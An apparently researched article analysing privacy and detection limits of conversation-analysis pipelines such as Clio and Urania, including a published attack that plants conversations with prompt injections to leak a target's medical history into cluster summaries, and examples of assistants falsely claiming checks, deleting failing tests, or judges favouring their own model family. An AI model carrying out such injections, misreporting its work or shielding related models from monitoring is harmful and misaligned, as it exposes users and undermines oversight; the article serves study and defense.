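The hypothetical attacker wants to learn a particular person's medical history. They already know the person's age, gender and at least one symptom, and have a list of diseases the person might have. The attacker can open several chatbot accounts, knows the minimum cluster size and can experiment with the models that the pipeline uses. They also need to see the clusters, either because the company publishes them or because an employee passes them on.

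The attacker holds conversations that resemble the target's, hoping the pipeline will group them together. The planted conversations also contain prompt injections, which are instructions that push the pipeline's models to put the target's medical details into the cluster's description. The minimum cluster size offers little protection because the planted conversations count toward it, so a cluster can pass with only one real person in it.

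Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio that they built from its published description, not Anthropic's own system. They mixed synthetic medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat and ran the attack against 100 synthetic targets. They also tried pipelines built on other model families, including Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and Meta's LLaMA.

The tests used two versions of the attacker. One always names a disease, guessing if the clusters don't help. The other, called "confident", names a disease only if it finds one in a cluster that matches the target, and otherwise abstains. The table shows the results when the attacker knew one symptom.

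| Models in the pipeline | Correct when the attacker always answers | Confident attacker abstains | Confident attacker's answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 35% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 81% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 83% | 100% |
| None (a guess from age, gender and symptom) | 22% | n/a | n/a |

The paper's headline figures describe different settings. Its conclusion reports success on "up to 65%" of medical chats with nearly 100% precision, which refers to the confident attack on Qwen, where the attacker gave an answer for 65% of targets. The equivalent figure for Claude is 17%. The 39% in the abstract is for Claude but includes lucky guesses, and the baseline for comparison is the 22% that an attacker could get right without seeing any clusters. Attacks came close to 100% success only with Qwen, when the attacker knew five symptoms and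 guessing alone would have been right half the time.

Claude models gave the best protection, perhaps because Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts for them. The copy of Clio may also have been weaker than the real system because it used the published labelling prompt, which lacks the privacy instruction that Tamkin and colleagues describe.

### Why the auditor missed it

Annamalai and colleagues left the auditor out of the main experiment and tested it separately. They gave it 163 cluster descriptions from which the confident attacker had correctly extracted a disease, 26 of them from the Claude pipeline. It flagged none of the 163 and gave the top score of 5 to more than half. Replacing the auditor with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no difference.

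An auditor that was right 98% of the time in one test thus caught nothing in another. In the first test, Tamkin and colleagues had inserted details such as names and addresses, while the descriptions in the second contained ages, genders and illnesses. The auditor justified its high scores by noting that there were no names or locations and that the medical conditions were common.

The first layer had the same weakness, so the layers failed together. In the Claude pipeline, the target's disease still appeared in 49% of the summaries, whereas only 1.5% of summaries in Anthropic's test contained private information. All of these conversations were about an illness, which explains part of the gap. Most of the rest comes from the auditor's scale, which doesn't count a disease as private unless a person's name is attached.

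Annamalai and colleagues count such a description as a leak, even though it identifies nobody to an ordinary reader, because Clio is presented as protecting privacy in general and its summarizing prompt bans identifying information "and so on", without limiting the ban to the examples it lists. They also tried the attack on API keys, which are secret codes that give software access to a service, and extracted the key from 56 of 100 conversations about coding. But the users in those conversations explicitly asked the chatbot to keep the key unchanged, which probably made it easier to extract.

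The reply is convincing about the medical cases. "An elderly man with a kidney infection" could describe many people, but it identifies a particular man to a reader who arranged for him to be in that cluster. Whether a description is private depends partly on what its readers already know, which the auditor can't tell from the text.

### Would this work on real traffic?

The attack gets much weaker as the sample grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the confident version extracted the disease of 26% of targets from a run on 1,000 conversations, 8% from 10,000 and 2% from 100,000. The 2% is two people out of 100, so the 100% precision at that sample size is based on two correct answers.

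Anthropic says the attack is possible but so difficult that the effort would far outweigh the reward. Attackers wouldn't know what question the researchers were asking or when to plant their conversations, because Anthropic reveals a study's time window only afterwards. Enough of the planted conversations would also have to end up in a small random sample of Claude's traffic, form a tight enough cluster, and get past both the auditor and the staff who read every description before release.

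Random sampling is the strongest part of this argument, but the experiments don't fully reflect it because they included every target's conversation in the sample from the start. Suppose users had 100 million conversations during a study's window and Anthropic sampled 250,000 of them. The target's conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of being sampled. An attacker who wanted about 50 planted conversations in the sample would need to plant around 20,000. If the attack then worked on 2% of the targets in the sample, its overall chance of success would be 1 in 20,000.

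Annamalai and colleagues answer that an attacker can compensate for sampling by planting more conversations. When they planted 1,000 conversations in a run of 100,000, these still joined the same cluster as 9% of targets in the Claude pipeline. However, the labelling model reads only 50 summaries from each cluster, so it would have about a 5% chance of reading the target's. The attack would therefore succeed less than 0.5% of the time, even if the target's conversation were certain to be in the sample.

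Their stronger point is that an attack that rarely succeeds can still do serious harm. A confident attacker knows when the attack has worked, and its failure against other people doesn't help the person exposed. They also doubt that human reviewers would notice. In a disguised version of the attack, only about 15% of the relevant descriptions from the Claude pipeline mentioned the target's age, gender or symptoms, and the attacker abstained 75% of the time, up from 74%. The experiments don't address the unknown time window.

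Anthropic's argument seems right for an outsider attacking a large random sample. It is less reassuring for small studies, and Annamalai and colleagues consider runs on 1,000 or 10,000 conversations inherently unsafe. The argument also doesn't settle the case of an outsider working with a curious employee, because Anthropic's threat model doesn't cover its internal use of the tool.

The privacy consultant Ted, in *Research highlight*, criticizes the 2024 paper for missing the possibility of planted conversations. Ted concedes that Clio may not need formal guarantees in practice, since Anthropic samples conversations, probably has good internal security and doesn't publish the data. But the paper presented Clio's design as private without any of those conditions. Anthropic's defense now relies on sampling and on keeping the time window secret until a study is over, and the data from at least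 the pilot studies is public.

### Groups

A system that never exposes an individual could still reveal something damaging about a community. Tamkin and colleagues list such violations of group privacy among Clio's remaining risks. Some findings about groups are harmless, such as their finding that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about care for the elderly. But if a study linked speakers of a minority language to a stigmatized illness or to benefit fraud, employers or officials might hold that against all speakers of the language, including those who had never used a chatbot.

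Clio's four layers are poorly suited to preventing analysis that singles out a community, because a cluster about that community could be large and its description would identify no individual. Clio does not support analysis by geography, which rules out one obvious way to single out a community, but it can compare languages.

Anthropic's threat model covers risks to members of small, identifiable groups. It deliberately excludes patterns across larger groups, because the research is meant to find them. It sets no fixed cutoff for a small group, since that depends on how sensitive the finding is. Anthropic says researchers and reviewers should address the risk to larger groups when they design and approve a study.

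## What minimum cluster sizes and differential privacy do to rare behavior

Anyone who knows Clio's minimum cluster size can calculate its effect on rare behavior. Tamkin and colleagues don't give the number, and neither does Anthropic in its 2026 appendix on the pilot with outside researchers. Annamalai and colleagues use "fewer than 50 chats" as an example of a cluster too small to keep. The examples below assume a minimum of 20 conversations from 20 different accounts in a run of 250,000 conversations, about the size of each pilot run. They apply to research releases, since Anthropic's safety investigations have no minimum.

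### What a minimum of 20 removes

A behavior that occurs once in 12,500 conversations will turn up 20 times, on average, in a sample of 250,000. The actual number varies by chance, and in about 47% of samples it would fall short of 20. To have a 95% chance of reaching 20, the behavior must be common enough to turn up 27.9 times on average, or about once in 9,000 conversations. (This uses the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events.)

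If a release contains no cluster for some behavior, a reader can say with 95% confidence only that the behavior occurs in fewer than about 1 in 9,000 conversations. If users had 100 million conversations during the study's window, a rate just under that limit would mean the behavior occurred in about 11,000 of them.

Even this assumes that the pipeline recognizes every case. If it recognizes only half, the limit of 27.9 applies to the recognized cases, so the true number could be twice as high and the limit loosens to 1 in 4,500. If it recognizes one in five, the limit is 1 in 1,800. The table shows how the limit changes with the minimum.

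| Minimum number of cases | Rate that produces the minimum on average | Highest rate compatible with absence, if the pipeline recognizes every case | The same, if it recognizes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no threshold) | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 42,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 12,500 | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 4,500 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
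| 100 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1,100 |

Anthropic's plan to raise its minimums after the Imperial College audit would move future studies down this table. A larger sample would move them back up, because the minimum is a fixed number of cases, not a share of the sample. With 1.25 million conversations and a minimum of 100, the limit would be about 1 in 10,700, slightly better than with 250,000 conversations and a minimum of 20. At 2024 prices, the extra million conversations would cost less than $1,000 per open-ended facet. In Google's ATLAS sample of nearly 15 million interactions, which has a minimum of 10 users, a use of Gemini could in principle qualify at a rate of about 1 in 1.5 million.

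Larger samples also weaken the planted-conversation attack that Annamalai and colleagues developed, so for once privacy and safety research want the same thing.

The limits in the table also assume that every case lands in the same cluster. If Claude words its summaries in five different ways and k-means produces five clusters of 19, the minimum removes all 95 cases, and a behavior that occurred once in 2,600 conversations disappears from the release. Anthropic Insights merges some small clusters instead of dropping them, but that may not help much. Twelve conversations in which Claude invented a legal citation might end up in a cluster of 40 called "Discuss legal documents", a label that doesn't mention invented citations.

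The account rule can remove more. Suppose a coding agent deletes files without permission in 60 conversations, all with the same 12 heavy users. The cluster easily has enough conversations but too few accounts.

Large clusters can also be removed. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that their privacy measures may remove important clusters, including some about public figures or organizations. If a model told 500 people the same falsehood about a small company, and the cluster's description identified the company, the privacy auditor should give it a 2 and remove it. The finding could pass the audit only if the description left out the company.

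### Failures spread across many topics

Suppose that in 20 of the run's 250,000 conversations, a model falsely claims to have checked something. One case concerns a tax form, another a spreadsheet, and another a bibliography. The pipeline groups conversations by task into clusters of 100, and the 20 cases fall into 20 different clusters.

All 20 clusters pass the minimum, so the release includes every case. But no label mentions the problem, because the facet covered the task and each label describes what most conversations in its cluster share.

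Lowering the minimum wouldn't help detect these 20 cases, and even a larger number might go undetected. If the model made false claims in 5% of conversations on every topic, the sample would contain 12,500 cases, and the labelling model would find two or three among its 50 summaries for each cluster, assuming the summaries recorded them. It could follow its instructions perfectly and still not mention false claims in any of the 2,500 labels. The limit of 1 in 9,000 therefore doesn't apply to behaviors that cut across topics, and the absence of a label sets almost no limit on how common they are.

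A facet about the assistant's conduct would help, but its summaries can still mention the topic. One might read "The assistant claimed to have reviewed a complete tax form" and another "The assistant claimed to have run the tests on a program". The embedding model may put the first near other summaries about taxes and the second near other summaries about code. Researchers could reduce this by asking for a description of the conduct that leaves out the topic.

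Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio identifies only patterns across many conversations and is not useful for rare but possibly very consequential cases, such as a single example of extreme misuse.

### The undisclosed number of clusters

The number of clusters, k, acts as another threshold. A small group of unusual conversations becomes visible only if it gets its own cluster center, and k-means places centers where they most reduce the total squared distance between conversations and their nearest centers.

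Splitting a cluster into two groups of n₁ and n₂ conversations, whose centers are a distance d apart, reduces J by:

`n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × d²`

For a cluster of 100, splitting off 20 unusual conversations gives 16d², while splitting the cluster in half gives 25d². The 20 must therefore be 1.25 times as far from the rest as the two halves of an ordinary cluster are from each other before giving them a new center helps as much as splitting the ordinary cluster. A single unusual conversation would have to be about five times as far away.

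Anthropic keeps its values of k secret so that people running spam networks can't keep each campaign just too small to form a distinct cluster. This is a good reason, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating how small a new kind of model failure must be to escape notice. That threshold is roughly the same as the one for spam campaigns.

Published examples give only hints. Tamkin and colleagues assume clusters of 100 in their cost estimate, and Liu and colleagues chose an average of about 150 for the simplified version of Clio they built for comparison. The pilot's public data shows how many clusters survived, such as the 97 on friction, but not how many the pipeline started with. Anthropic could let an outside auditor plant artificial failures in a test run and report privately how many it took to produce a visible cluster.

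### Tallies and the election analysis

Tallies avoid the dilution problem because software counts every conversation that gets a particular answer, whatever its topic. The resulting numbers can be very small. In an analysis before the 2026 midterms, Anthropic found that 0.002% of 250,000 conversations, or about five, violated its election policies. The conversations were a random sample of US consumer chats on Claude.ai from September 21 to 27, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026).

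The sample may have contained fewer violations. EconoTimes reports that another figure from the analysis, the 0.01% of conversations in which people asked for recommendations on candidates or ballot measures, was the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. If the 0.002% is also an upper end, the sample probably contained one violation, since the upper limit for one observed case is about 5.6 cases. If it is the observed share, the sample contained between four and six violations. Five would be compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 154,000 and 1 in 21,000.

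A minimum of 20 would have excluded counts of one and five, so Anthropic must have used a much lower minimum for this tally or none, and it is unclear which. An analysis that can report five cases is far more informative about rare misuse than a release that drops everything below 20.

The choice of denominator also affects how rare the violations look. Elections or voting came up in 0.51% of the sample, or about 1,275 conversations. Five violations would be 0.4% of those, or one in 255. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting. If the same 0.4% of them had broken the rules, violations would have risen tenfold as a share of all conversations, to about 0.02%, with no change in how people used Claude for elections. Anthropic says misuse "remained rare", which would fairly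 describe 0.02% of all conversations but is more debatable for one in 255 election conversations.

A better way to measure something this rare is to sample only the conversations where it could occur. At the September rate, 250,000 conversations about elections would contain about 980 violations, enough to meet any minimum in the table and to show what kinds of violations they were. Finding 250,000 election conversations would require screening about 49 million conversations, which would cost around $16,000 with Claude 3 Haiku at 2024 prices.

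### Recovering withheld counts

In the pilot data, Anthropic withholds tallies that fall below the minimum number of users, as well as small overlaps between clusters. Readers can sometimes work out the missing number by subtraction. Suppose a facet records whether the assistant claimed to have checked something it could not have seen. Of 250,000 conversations, the release lists 248,600 as "no" and 1,388 as "cannot tell", and withholds the number for "yes". Subtracting the two published numbers from the total shows that the withheld number is 12.

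This works only if each conversation falls under exactly one option, the total is public and only one number is missing. If the release withheld two of the three numbers, a reader could recover only their sum. Rounding percentages to whole numbers could also make the result wrong by thousands of conversations.

Recovering a withheld count this way helps safety researchers, who can learn much more about how often a model makes false claims from a count of 12 than from a blank cell. Statistical offices often prevent this by withholding a second number that would otherwise have been safe to publish. If Anthropic did the same, the tables would lose some of their most interesting entries.

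Subtraction helps less with open-ended facets. A reader can subtract the sizes of the released clusters from the total to learn how many conversations are missing, but not what those conversations had in common.

A minimum cluster size alone does not protect privacy when someone can compare two releases. Suppose a company publishes a count of 140 conversations about gambling debts, then repeats the analysis with one customer's only conversation added and publishes a count of 141. Both counts are far above any minimum, but together they reveal what that customer talked about. Anthropic reduces this risk by drawing a new sample from a different time window for each study, and says it would reconsider the risk if it ran several studies on one sample.

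### From k-anonymity to differential privacy

Minimum cluster sizes are related to the older idea of k-anonymity, where k is unrelated to the number of clusters. A dataset is k-anonymous if every person in it looks the same as at least k − 1 others on the details an outsider might know, such as age, gender and postcode. If a table of patients is 20-anonymous, a neighbor who knows these details about a patient can't narrow down which row is his to fewer than 20.

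Two weaknesses of k-anonymity also apply to clusters. If all 20 rows list the same illness, the neighbor learns the man's diagnosis without finding his row. And if the neighbor wrote 19 of the rows, the remaining row must be the man's. An attacker can defeat a minimum cluster size the same way, by planting conversations. Liu and colleagues describe Clio's protection as only loosely related to k-anonymity. A table has a fixed set of columns that could identify someone, but any phrase in a written description might identify them.

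Differential privacy takes a different approach. It limits how much one record can affect the release, whatever the other records contain and whatever the reader already knows. Let M be the whole procedure that turns conversations into a release. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible outcomes E:

`Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ`

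ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can multiply the probability of an outcome, and δ (delta) adds a small allowance to that limit. Setting ε = 1 limits the multiplier to about 2.7, so if a report had a 10% chance of mentioning gambling debts without a customer's conversation, adding it could raise the chance to at most about 27%. A reader who sees gambling debts in the report therefore learns little about whether that customer's conversation was in the data.

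To meet this condition, the procedure has to include randomness, usually noise added to counts. In the example of the two releases, noise would blur the difference between 140 and 141. The guarantee also holds when an attacker has planted most of the other records.

### How many cases a private report needs

The same definition limits what a private report can reveal about rare behavior. Suppose a label describes a behavior so specific that it can't appear unless at least one conversation shows the behavior. Let p_k be the probability that the label appears when k records show it, so that p₀ = 0. Adding one record at a time gives:

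`p₁ ≤ δ`

`p₂ ≤ e^ε · δ + δ`

`p₃ ≤ e^(2ε) · δ + e^ε · δ + δ`

Each additional record multiplies the previous limit by e^ε and adds another δ. The sum is a geometric series:

`p_k ≤ δ(e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)`

The table gives the highest possible probability of reporting the behavior when δ is one in a million.

| Records showing the behavior | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
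| 5 | 0.002% | 0.009% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.3% | above 100% |
| 14 | 0.2% | 70% | above 100% |
| 20 | 3.4% | above 100% | above 100% |

When the formula gives a value above 100%, it no longer limits the chance of producing a label. With ε = 1, the maximum chance rises sharply, from 1.3% for ten cases to 70% for 14. The chance in a real system may be lower.

A strong formal guarantee thus hides about as many behaviors as an ordinary minimum cluster size of 10 to 20. It also protects against planted conversations and comparisons between releases, which a minimum does not. Better engineering cannot remove this limit on discovery, because it follows from the definition of differential privacy. To protect the person involved, the guarantee keeps the chance that a single catastrophic failure appears in the report to one in a million.

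The calculation assumes that p₀ is zero. If a system sometimes reports a behavior that never occurred, it can also report a rare one more often. With ε = 1 and a 1% chance of a false report, a behavior with four real cases could have up to a 55% chance of being reported. But at that rate, a system with 200 labels for behaviors that never occurred would produce about two false reports per release, and readers could not tell which reports were false.

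### How Urania builds its summaries

Google's Urania applies differential privacy to the whole route from conversations to published summaries. Liu and colleagues describe these steps:

1. A language model summarizes each conversation and an embedding model converts the summary into a position, much as in Clio.
2. A differentially private version of k-means produces a set of slightly inaccurate cluster centers. The system assigns each conversation to the nearest center but never releases the assignments.
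3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold.
4. For a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster, a language model chooses up to five relevant keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the words with the highest results.
5. A language model writes the cluster's summary from those keywords alone.

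The model that writes the published text receives neither conversations nor summaries of them. A prompt injection could make the model in step 4 choose the wrong keywords, but it couldn't get a patient's medical history into the report, because only a few words from the list pass to step 5. Liu and colleagues can therefore prove their guarantee without assuming that any language model follows its instructions.

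Clustering, cluster sizes and keyword counts each have their own privacy setting, ε, and the guarantee for the whole pipeline uses the sum of the three. Clustering also has a δ, which carries over unchanged. If each ε were 1, the total would be 3, and one conversation could make an outcome up to about 20 times as likely. Smaller values protect people better but add more noise at every step.

The keyword list has about 200 entries, and Liu and colleagues tried four ways of building it. The first draws words from public conversations, and the second starts with that list and has a model suggest additions from private ones. The third asks a language model for three to five keywords per private conversation, and the fourth uses a standard formula to find distinctive words in the private conversations. Wherever private conversations contribute words, a procedure called partition selection admits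 only those that enough conversations share. As in the table above, a word for a new kind of failure that is used in only a few conversations has almost no chance of getting onto the list.

Even a listed word may not get into a summary. Because one conversation can contribute five keywords, the noise on each count must be large enough to hide all five. With an ε of 1 for this step, about two of the 200 keywords in each cluster would get a noisy count of 20 or more even though no conversation used them, so a genuine keyword would have to appear around 20 times in the sample to stand out. The 20 false claims from the earlier example, one per cluster, would be indistinguishable from noise.

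Liu and colleagues compared Urania with their simplified Clio on the same conversations. They measured whether the summaries shared phrases and topics, compared their embeddings, and had language models judge their quality. They conclude that Urania extracts meaningful insights while protecting privacy, and it was more robust than the simplified Clio in a separate test of leakage. This is encouraging for common uses of a chatbot, but it doesn't help much with rare failures, because the comparison used the simplified Clio's output as a stand-in for the truth. A failure that both systems missed would count as agreement.

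The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each person. Someone who had 14 conversations about a rare illness would count as 14 records. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the chance that the illness appears in the report could be as high as 70%, even if nobody else mentioned it. Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a user's conversations together to future work.

### Counting behaviors named in advance

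*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a newer method that offers that protection but can't discover new concepts. It uses a list of concepts fixed in advance from public data or data set aside for the purpose. Each record gets a weight for the few concepts that fit it best, and its weights add up to at most 1. The system then sums each concept's weights across all records, adds noise to the totals and releases the leading concepts with their noisy totals. Razeghi calls this release a semantic plan.

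A language model turns the plan into a written report without seeing anything else from the private data. Software then rejects any draft that mentions a concept missing from the plan or misstates any of its numbers, comparisons or rankings. The software can't check whether the plan itself describes the conversations completely or accurately.

To protect users instead of single records, the system adds up each user's weights and scales them down if the sum exceeds a limit, B. With B = 5, someone with 40 conversations about the same problem would add only 5 to the total. The noise has to be large enough to hide a contribution of 5, and the privacy guarantee then holds however many conversations the person had.

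The limit of roughly 14 cases applies to labels whose appearance reveals that someone showed the behavior, which a fixed list of concepts can avoid. If "claimed to have checked something it had not seen" is on a public list, and the developer publishes a noisy count for every item, the label appears whether or not the behavior ever happened, and only the count depends on the conversations.

Suppose the noisy count for a behavior is zero in a run of 250,000 conversations. With ε = 1 per conversation and the kind of whole-number noise Urania uses, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 1 in 59,000, if the model recognizes every case. The limit would be 1 in 83,000 with an exact count of zero, and 1 in 9,000 if the count were withheld for being below a minimum of 20. So for a behavior someone has already named, adding noise can hide much less than withholding small counts, and it provides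 a formal privacy guarantee.

The advantage shrinks when the privacy guarantee must cover whole users or many facets. If each user may contribute up to five cases and the guarantee covers the whole user, the limit rises to about 1 in 19,000. If 15 facets share a total ε of 1 per conversation, it rises to about 1 in 6,900, which is worse than under the minimum of 20. A sample of a million conversations would lower the 15-facet limit to about 1 in 28,000.

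Razeghi designed the method to recover the largest totals and tested it on consumer complaints and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, not on chatbot conversations. A developer would have to adapt it to look for rare failures. Releasing only the leading concepts would usually leave such failures out, but in one version the system adds noise to every total before choosing which to release, so it could publish all of them without weakening the privacy guarantee. The list of concepts should also keep conduct separate from topics. Otherwise a conversation's weight might be split evenly between "tax help" and "false reassurance", and 20 false reassurances would count as 10.

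Because the concepts stay the same between runs, a developer could compare a model's rate of false reassurance before and after an update. The developer couldn't do this with cluster sizes, because every run groups conversations differently.

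## What model-written summaries leave out and exaggerate

A pipeline can count misbehavior only if a model recognizes it in the transcript. Clio's published accuracy figures are high, but they mostly measure how well Claude identifies what a conversation was about. Judging whether the assistant behaved well is a different and often harder task.

### The 2024 validation

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand. Raters compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries of them and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Half of the conversations were a random sample from Claude.ai, and the other half ended with a turn that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful. The team also reviewed 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. These mistakes were often minor, such as a request to analyze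 a stock in a cluster about business case studies.

Clio's developers then tested it on artificial conversations with known topics. They chose 20 ordinary topics, such as financial planning, and 18 concerning ones, such as making illegal drugs. Claude wrote about 19,500 conversations for each set, in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered them without access to the list of topics, and Claude then matched each cluster to the topic that fit it best. This put 94% of the ordinary conversations under the right topic, but only 84% of the concerning ones. Random guessing would have been right for 5% of the ordinary conversations.

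| What the test measured | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that accurately reflect the exchange | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster titles that fit their contents | 99% | 96% |
| Titles of broader categories that fit their contents | 95% | 99% |
| Artificial conversations that end up under the right topic | 94% | 84% |

Tamkin and colleagues say the score dropped to 84% partly because Claude is reluctant to engage with harmful material. Claude both wrote the test conversations and processed them, so this reluctance could have lowered the score at both stages. Some of the concerning topics also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices. The hand checks are somewhat reassuring, since raters found the summaries of real flagged conversations slightly more accurate than those of ordinary ones. But an accurate summary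 can still be vague. When raters rejected the title of a flagged cluster, it was usually because the title described the harm too generically.

None of these figures measures how well Claude detects its own misbehavior. In its 2026 guidance for outside researchers, Anthropic explains that the 2024 paper measured accuracy on facets about topics and did not validate facets in which Claude judges a model's behavior or a user's emotional state. Anthropic says nobody should cite the published figures in support of facets of that kind.

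As in the tax-form example, a summary can describe the topic correctly and miss how the assistant behaved. Only the topics of the artificial conversations were known, not any faults in the assistant's replies, so a pipeline that overlooked every false statement by the assistant could still have scored 94%.

The hand-checked sample was also small. Of its 100 summaries, 93 were accurate, so the true accuracy rate for ordinary conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

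### What summaries leave out

Raters most often complained that summaries of long conversations covering several topics sometimes left out some of the user's requests. Claude tended to keep the more harmful requests if there were any. This helps people looking for misuse, but is less helpful for finding misbehavior by the AI, which can occur even when every request is harmless.

The two-sentence limit makes such omissions hard to avoid. In the cost estimate by Tamkin and colleagues, a summary is a tenth as long as an average transcript. A session with a coding agent might run to 100,000 tokens, and a two-sentence summary would be a thousandth as long. If the agent ran 150 commands to repair a booking system and deleted a test that kept failing, the summary might be "The assistant fixed a bug in a booking system and ran the tests." That would fairly describe nearly everything the agent did,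 but it would leave out the deleted test.

A facet about conduct would use both sentences of the summary to describe what the assistant did, but a long session may contain more faults than two sentences can cover. Even if the summary mentions two faults, the conversation goes into only one cluster. If the assistant flattered the user and invented a source, the conversation might count only as flattery, and the cluster for invented sources would be too small. The same happens to the roughly 10% of conversations that cover several topics, so in a run of 250,000, about 25,000 would have at least one topic that the clusters don't count.

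Summaries also omit things because the summarizing model misunderstands the conversation. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it may invent details, misread slang, or miss sarcasm and recent news. Each of these errors could hide misbehavior. If a user writes "brilliant, that's fixed everything" after a third failed repair, the summary may record the user as satisfied. If the assistant wrongly insists that a recent event never happened, a summarizing model trained before the event may record that the assistant corrected the user's mistake.

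### What facets and labels exaggerate

An analyst worried about these omissions might ask what the assistant did wrong in each conversation. This creates the opposite problem, because Claude will name a fault in every conversation unless the question allows another answer. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical facet about users' attitudes to running. Claude might record that someone who asks for book recommendations dislikes running, because they seem to prefer sitting still.

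An absurd answer is easy to spot when the question is about running, but harder to spot when it is about misconduct, because every answer sounds plausible. If 1% of 250,000 conversations contained a real fault, a facet that required an answer would still produce 250,000 descriptions of faults, 247,500 of them trivial or unfounded. Clustering would then group these under convincing names.

Anthropic gives examples of how ordinary behavior can acquire an alarming description:

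- legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice"
- agreement with the user becomes "uncritical sycophancy"
- a correct answer without hedging becomes "overconfidence"

Part of the exaggeration comes from Claude's tendency to name a problem when asked to describe harms, and the rest comes from Clio's prompts. The prompt for naming base clusters instructs the model not to hesitate to describe harmful topics specifically. The prompts for proposing and merging broader categories go further and state that names clearly describing harmful behavior are "slightly preferred". Any exaggeration from that preference enters at the upper levels of the tree, which analysts usually see first.

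These instructions make sense for safety investigators, who would rather check a harmless cluster than miss a dangerous one, and who can open the conversations if authorized. An outside researcher who sees only the label can't check it against the conversations.

Labeling can hide rare faults, but it can also exaggerate moderately common ones, making a cluster sound worse than its typical conversation. A label should reflect most of the summaries in a cluster, but it should also distinguish the cluster from its neighbors. If 30 of 100 conversations about investing contain an overconfident forecast, overconfidence may be what most distinguishes the cluster, and the label may become "Give overconfident investment advice." A reader who assumes that label describes all 100 conversations would overstate the problem more than threefold.

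Anthropic's staff caught at least one misleading facet in the pilot while reviewing cluster descriptions before release. They removed it from the results of the Oxford team, which studied how people feel while using Claude, because they strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Plausible but wrong descriptions would have been much harder to catch this way.

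### Do models go easy on their own family?

In Clio, Claude models read conversations with other Claude models. The models doing the reading might notice a fault but excuse it, or miss it because they share a blind spot, such as a false belief that both models picked up in training. Most of the relevant experiments have a language model judge other models' answers and measure whether it favors models from its own developer or series.

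The closest match to a categorical facet comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked 12 models to decide whether answers met specific yes/no criteria. For code and for simple writing instructions such as "no commas", software could determine the right verdict. For medical chats, they used the majority vote of five models. They then calculated this ratio for each judge:

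`R = share of its family's failures that it passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes`

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient toward both. This version of the measure excludes the judge's own answers from the family, which suits Clio, where one Claude model often reads another's work.

| Judge | Code | Writing instructions | Medical chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.62 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
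| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.70 | 1.07 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 11.91 | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.20 | 1.11 | 0.72 |

The Claude models were clearly lenient toward their own family on code and slightly harsh toward it on medical chats. But the votes of five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, determined the right answers for the medical chats, which probably makes Sonnet 4.5's bias look smaller than it is.

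How much a ratio of 1.6 matters depends on how many failures the judge already misses. If a model overlooks 5% of unrelated models' failures and 8% of its own family's, it would find 920 of its family's 1,000 real failures instead of 950, which hardly changes the estimate. If it overlooks 50% and 80%, it would find 200 instead of 500. Leniency therefore does the most damage on subtle faults that the judge already tends to miss. GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly overall, so its ratio of nearly 12 may come from a small number of mistakes.

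They found that, on the medical chats, judges favored their own answers more when the criterion described something bad, so that "yes" meant a fault. Facets about misbehavior can take the same form, such as "Does the assistant claim to have checked something it could not have seen?", and may be prone to the same bias. The judges' bias was also stronger for criteria about communication and about referring people to emergency care than for those about accuracy.

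Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied model judges that choose between two answers. A judge might support its own model family more than others because that family's answers are better, so the researchers measured bias by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. In 9,312 judgments by four families of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), every family got more support from its own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. These figures probably overstate the risk for facets, because Clio doesn't ask Claude to choose between answers, and Pombal and colleagues found the bias much stronger in that format than with yes/no criteria.

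The two studies differ on the cause. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favored text they could easily predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found a weaker link with predictability and a stronger one with whether a judge recognized its own writing.

Not all judge models show this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges gave higher scores to models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. A side analysis in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) compared judges from the GPT and Gemini families and found no consistent advantage for either judge's own family.

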